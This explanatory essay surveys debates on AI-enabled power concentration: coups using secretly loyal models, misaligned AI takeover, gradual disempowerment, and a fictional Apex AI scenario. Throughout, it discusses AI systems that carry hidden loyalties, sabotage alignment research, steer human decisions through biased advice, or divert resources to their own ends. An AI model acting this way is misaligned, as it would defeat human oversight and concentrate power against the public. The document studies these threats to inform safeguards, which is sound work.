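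Audits for hidden loyalties also help against both dangers, because they look for concealed goals, which a misaligned AI may have too. Forethought wants security strict enough to stop even senior executives from secretly altering a model or taking an unrestricted copy. The same controls would make it harder for misaligned AI to pass its goals on to the next generation of models. They would also keep out thieves, who might well rule worse than the developers if they took power.

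By late 2026, outsiders had some of the access that such audits need. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

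These arrangements give more people a chance to notice tampering, and someone planning a coup would have to deceive the evaluators as well as the company's own staff. But the evaluators still depend on the company for access, and an executive could misuse the power to redact to hide something. They therefore offer weaker protection than an audit that the company's leaders cannot limit.

### Safeguards that move power

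Hadshar told Qureshi in a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that auditing models for secret loyalties might stop companies from staging coups but also make companies less able to act as a check on government. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to switch off its systems if a government used them to seize power, and an audit would remove it. Government oversight of AI companies also makes a company coup harder, but it gives officials more opportunity to abuse their position.

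The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why neither side will easily accept the other's safeguards. The court's majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk, but the same ability would let the well-meaning company Hadshar describes stop an illegal order. She said there was no robust answer to whether companies or governments deserve more trust. Some people expect a company to govern more competently, while others prefer governments because they represent people and face stronger checks.

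Sharing access to the best AI would spread power more widely. Hadshar wants several branches of government to have it, so that a legislature or court could keep up with an executive that uses AI. Sharing makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, but does less to address misalignment. If every branch used the same misaligned model, sharing could even give the model more places to act. Hadshar warns of a similar problem with AI tools that help people coordinate, because plotters could use them too.

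Buying military AI from several suppliers protects against both dangers better than buying from one. A hidden loyalty in one company's AI would not give anyone control of the whole force, and a single misaligned model would not control it either, provided the suppliers' models did not share the same fault. Forethought also wants no single person to be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, since a president could otherwise give the same illegal order to every supplier's machines.

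A participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that merging AI development into one national project would make human takeover more likely and misaligned takeover less likely. Suppose, again for illustration, that a merger raised the chance of human takeover by 5 percentage points and cut the chance of AI takeover by 1. Expected harm would fall by half a unit if human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, but rise by 4 units if the two are equally bad. Forethought advises against a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and recommends strong protections against a coup if a merger goes ahead.

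Davidson hopes that fear of coups could persuade governments to slow AI development even if evidence of misalignment is too weak to convince them. Another commenter worried that leaders might respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies and racing faster against rival countries. The reply was that only one person or a small group can win such a contest, so almost everyone, including most of those leaders, would be better off cooperating to prevent coups.

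## 2025 and 2026: power grabs compared with gradual erosion

Davidson takes the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues described less seriously than an AI takeover. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on their paper, he argues that the most convincing versions of this gradual loss either require misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. The second outcome is extreme power concentration, in which very few people make the important decisions about the future, however they gained that power. Davidson accepts that all humans could lose power even if developers solve alignment, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

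The guess came after a couple of days' work and depends on what counts as solving alignment. Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied in the comments that the danger doesn't require misaligned AI if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well. He agreed with Davidson only if the word means something far more demanding, such as doing what humanity would want on full reflection. Davidson answered that gradual disempowerment by AI aligned in the weaker sense still worried him much less than AI that seeks power. One of Kulveit's coauthors thought Davidson's standard was too high, since a risk can deserve attention even if it is less likely than a coup.

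### Who would own the economy

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose economic influence along with their wages. Davidson points out that, by default, humans will still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies should push their pay down towards the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them little to save. Governments could tax any pay above that cost at more than 50% and give the money to people. Most people might own very little, but humans as a whole would stay rich, and AI advisers could invest for them.

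One critic compared this to reassuring monkeys that humans will never dominate the economy because humans will multiply until they earn only enough to live on. Davidson replied that the human economy produces nothing for monkeys, whereas an AI economy would still have human customers. The critic also noted that some companies make profits despite competition and reinvest them. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs.

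Kulveit's main objection was that property and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so people would depend on the state more. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses their savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. The same person added that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Davidson thought such restrictions would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest. These points give ordinary people good reason to worry, but they don't explain how the richest owners, or the officials who enforce property rights, would lose out to AI.

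### Who would shape culture

Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture because they decide what sells. He thinks people exploited by AI would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replied that this argument takes people's tastes as given, although culture largely shapes them. As an example, he said that anonymous X accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are.

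Davidson noted that people would own the AI that produces culture. But the person answering for Kulveit pointed out that the owners might be shareholders in a company that competes to produce the most effective clickbait. Nobody involved has to intend the effect on the audience.

Another co-author objected that Davidson had considered the economy, culture and the state separately, when the paper's argument is that losses in one speed up losses in the others. The worst case would be a culture that favours handing power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary competition could push culture that way. He was less sure that this would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better.

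### Whether leaders could lose control

Davidson finds total disempowerment hardest to imagine in the case of the state. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If developers had solved alignment, these people could ask truthful, superhuman AI advisers where events were heading, and they would have strong reason to stop before they lost control themselves.

Kulveit thinks this misdescribes large institutions, where the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. Government AI might serve the state as an institution, and officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. Or it might serve a particular person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice that the AI was sidelining them and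 change its goals.

Forethought's argument about singular loyalty applies here, since an AI workforce loyal to the president could replace the very people Kulveit expects to resist.

Leaders could also see the danger and still fail to act together. Davidson thinks a handful of people who deal with one another repeatedly should be able to cooperate, especially with AI's help. One of the paper's authors replied that a leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and that each such bargain would pressure rivals to make their own. Leaders who cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, often with no obviously right answer.

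David Duvenaud, another co-author, was less certain. He said in the discussion of the original paper that the disagreement depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. AI diplomats might end an arms race between neighbouring states. They might also compete to make threats they can't take back, or refuse to share power for fear of losing it later. No evidence settles this, because nobody has yet seen states bargain through AI of that kind.

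### Kings who became figureheads

Duvenaud suggested two precedents in an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin. Kings once had absolute power but became figureheads, and the English aristocracy missed most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution even though it owned all the land. Kulveit made a similar point about Britain's tax office, which collects money in His Majesty's name although the king no longer has much say in how much it collects or how the government spends it.

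A commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and British kings sensibly gave up their remaining power after the French executed Louis XVI. The commenter argued that the AI equivalent would be violent takeovers in some countries and peaceful surrender in others, which looks more like misaligned takeover than gradual disempowerment.

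The same commenter saw a closer parallel in the influence of writers. Most of the best writers were commoners, and they persuaded some aristocratic readers that the people should have more power. AI that produced most of the world's culture might similarly persuade people to give up power. But the French court tolerated Voltaire's opinions because hardly anyone else was as witty. If AI made wit common, groups defending human control might produce equally engaging material with 1% of the funding.

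Another commenter added that medieval kings had never been as powerful as they claimed, since they depended on lords who could remove them. This weakens the precedent further, because kings lost power to people whose support they needed, and a ruler with an obedient AI workforce would need far less support. Still, the history shows that a title can survive for centuries after its holders lose their power, so Davidson can't simply assume that people with formal authority over AI will keep actual control of it.

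### Intention and speed

Hadshar offers a way to sort these scenarios in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*. She asks whether humans or AI systems end up with the power, and whether somebody deliberately sought it or it resulted from forces that nobody planned. The four combinations roughly match the terms used here:

| | Humans end up with power | AI ends up with power |
|---|---|---|
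| **Deliberate** | Power grab | Misaligned takeover |
| **Unplanned** | Concentration through economic and social forces | Gradual disempowerment |

Davidson finds it much more convincing that power would concentrate in a few people without anyone planning it than that everyone would lose power. The few who own capital and control AI could let markets and culture take their course while everyone else lost influence. He distinguishes this from a power grab because the elite need not seek power illegitimately, though the result is similar.

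Hadshar expects most real cases to be mixtures and doesn't think the boundaries are worth arguing over. Similarly, Duvenaud says that when change is slow, seizing power is hard to tell apart from growing fast enough to survive competition. He asks whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab. Under the definition used here, neither does, because both are legitimate. But a company that began by competing fairly could later use its position to escape the law, and outsiders might struggle to tell when its growth became a power grab.

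Hadshar distinguishes speed from intention. In one of her scenarios, a group of politicians carries out a ten-year plan to turn a democracy into a dictatorship and then seize power over the rest of the world, which would be slow but entirely deliberate. In another, companies release extremely persuasive AI before anyone has built defences against it, because competition keeps them from holding back. Public understanding could then collapse within months without anybody wanting it to. When a commenter suggested using time as one of the two dimensions, Hadshar replied that deliberate scenarios may well tend to be faster, but that intention and speed are still different.

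The distinction matters for prevention because investigators might uncover the politicians' plan, but in the second case there would be no conspiracy to find. Hadshar told Qureshi that, if she had to choose, she would worry more about powerful people acting strategically, and that she expects them to do so. She was unsure how sharp the distinction is, since it may sometimes make sense to treat an impersonal force as an adversary.

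### Power concentrating or shifting to many AIs

Hadshar hesitates to describe all of this as power concentration. AI could instead cause a power shift, in which many actors still share power but none of them is human. She has no firm view on which is more likely.

Duvenaud's analogy for gradual disempowerment describes a power shift of this kind. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of them have loyal human representatives. Other people in the city care only about their own growth. The representatives see what is happening, but people who don't have to look after monkeys earn more, so the representatives lose influence. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

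Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of such a scenario. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, as do several groups of countries. Their AI doesn't seek power but doesn't fully share human goals. People who hand more decisions to it get ahead of their neighbours, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that AI deserves to inherit the world. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts more than 99% of what it produces to its own purposes. Davidson found this scenario coherent but doubted that culture would change so far, partly because new generations usually drive such changes and older people would no longer be dying off. One of the paper's authors answered that older people usually lose influence well before they die.

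Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AI researchers could work on the problem for years, and they would either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, in which case the scenario would be an ordinary misaligned takeover. He then tried to make the scenario work with alignment solved by supposing that companies choose not to sell truthful AI because it makes them look bad. He found this more persuasive than he had expected, but still didn't consider it a large threat.

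### Concentration without a coup

In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar expects a mixture of power grabs, economic forces and damage to people's ability to understand events. Each makes the others more likely. Whoever seizes a leading company or government gains wealth and control over information. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a later power grab easier, and people can't organise to stop one if they can't tell what is happening.

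The first economic force concerns labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Hadshar told Qureshi that even a billionaire finds it hard to turn money into that much work, because people have particular skills, refuse some jobs and become harder to coordinate in large numbers. An owner of AI could buy more computing power and make more copies of the AI, which would turn money into work much faster than is possible now.

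Even without censorship, public understanding could suffer if an unnoticed flaw in training led AI advisers to favour the companies that built them. When Qureshi doubted that people would trust such advice, Hadshar replied that events may move too fast for anyone to follow without AI, and that the sources journalists and judges use may matter more than what the general public reads. Duvenaud expects people to notice the bias and keep using the advisers anyway, much as they use Wikipedia knowing it is slanted on some political topics.

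Hadshar doesn't expect a country such as the United States to abolish elections. She imagines parties using biased AI from big technology companies to help choose their candidates, who then compete to offer the best state handouts to voters without jobs. Voters get richer and are content, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what people believe.

Her fictional scenario shows how the three forces might combine. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds systems that can do AI research as well as human scientists, with rivals in China and elsewhere only months behind. The US government responds by placing all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

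By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, which would give them 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, predict collapse and a Chinese lead if the president blocks it. Citizens who ask their AI advisers hear that the merger is good for the country, because most of those advisers come from Apex or Paradox. The proposal fails. By 2035 the American economy has tripled and the executives could openly take over the council, but they don't need to because AI systems already steer every major decision in their favor.

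Deliberate action still matters in Hadshar's story, even without the robots that surround the White House in Forethought's story of Project Prometheus. Apex's systems have a secret loyalty to Apex, and Hadshar leaves open whether anyone planted it. The story also requires two companies to control nearly every source of information. If openly available models stayed only months behind the best models, as they were at the end of 2026, people could get advice that neither company controlled.

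### Whether governments need their citizens

The Apex story assumes that a government becomes less interested in its citizens once its revenue comes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues describe how governments depend on their citizens, and Hadshar adds that healthy, contented citizens work better and are less likely to rebel. One of the gradual disempowerment authors went further, suggesting that even terrible governments have mostly refrained from killing or starving large parts of their populations because they needed those people.

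Kulveit and colleagues' evidence from oil states fits this argument, but a commenter on Hadshar's notes offered Norway as a counterexample. It was already a rich democracy when it found oil and didn't become noticeably more authoritarian. People who already have nearly everything they want gain less from a coup, and the commenter thought that even if resources came to provide 95% of Norway's income, its poorest tenth would live better than the richest tenth of any major Western country does today.

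A critic first cited Nigeria or Congo as the more common case, and answered that rival groups might still fear for their survival and fight for control. The Norway commenter replied that the claim was only about countries that were already rich and democratic, but admitted that this left only Norway, which gets far less than 95% of its income from oil. Norway also still needs its people to work, pay tax and defend the country, so it shows that strong institutions can survive a large windfall, but not that they can survive after citizens have lost all their economic leverage.

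Generosity might replace some of that leverage. Another commenter argued that AI could make its owners so rich that a few mildly altruistic ones could support everyone else with perhaps a millionth of their wealth. Sceptics replied that people with great power over outsiders have usually treated them badly, and that people tend to adopt beliefs that suit their interests. One pointed out that Europeans found religious reasons for enslaving Africans just when their colonies needed cheap labour.

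Davidson suggests making citizens less dependent on the government's continuing goodwill. The government could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the returns. It would not have to vote for new payments every year, though it would still have to respect people's ownership of the investments.

### When concentration becomes a catastrophe

Even extreme inequality of power might be temporary or fairly benign. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, therefore require that an actor gains great power through AI and uses it to severely disempower most people, and that the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully challenge or reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who hand important decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace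 it and institutions able to change the arrangement, so anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain how all realistic ways to regain control would disappear.

Hadshar suggests several reasons why a regime that took power using AI might last. Rival powers helped bring down Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, but a single world power would have no rivals. AI could also keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. Several powers might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world among themselves, if such agreements prove technically possible.

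She also takes more hopeful possibilities seriously. The rulers of a very rich world could afford to make everyone comfortable, although most people would still have no say in how they lived. Power might stay spread out if AI turns out less capable than expected, or if people distrust it too much to rely on it.

Davidson argues that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait because the process is slow, and people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have AI to help. Coups and AI takeovers, by contrast, may leave no time to respond. This argument assumes that people will still be able to recognise what is happening and act on it. In the Apex story, they lose that ability before the executives have complete control.
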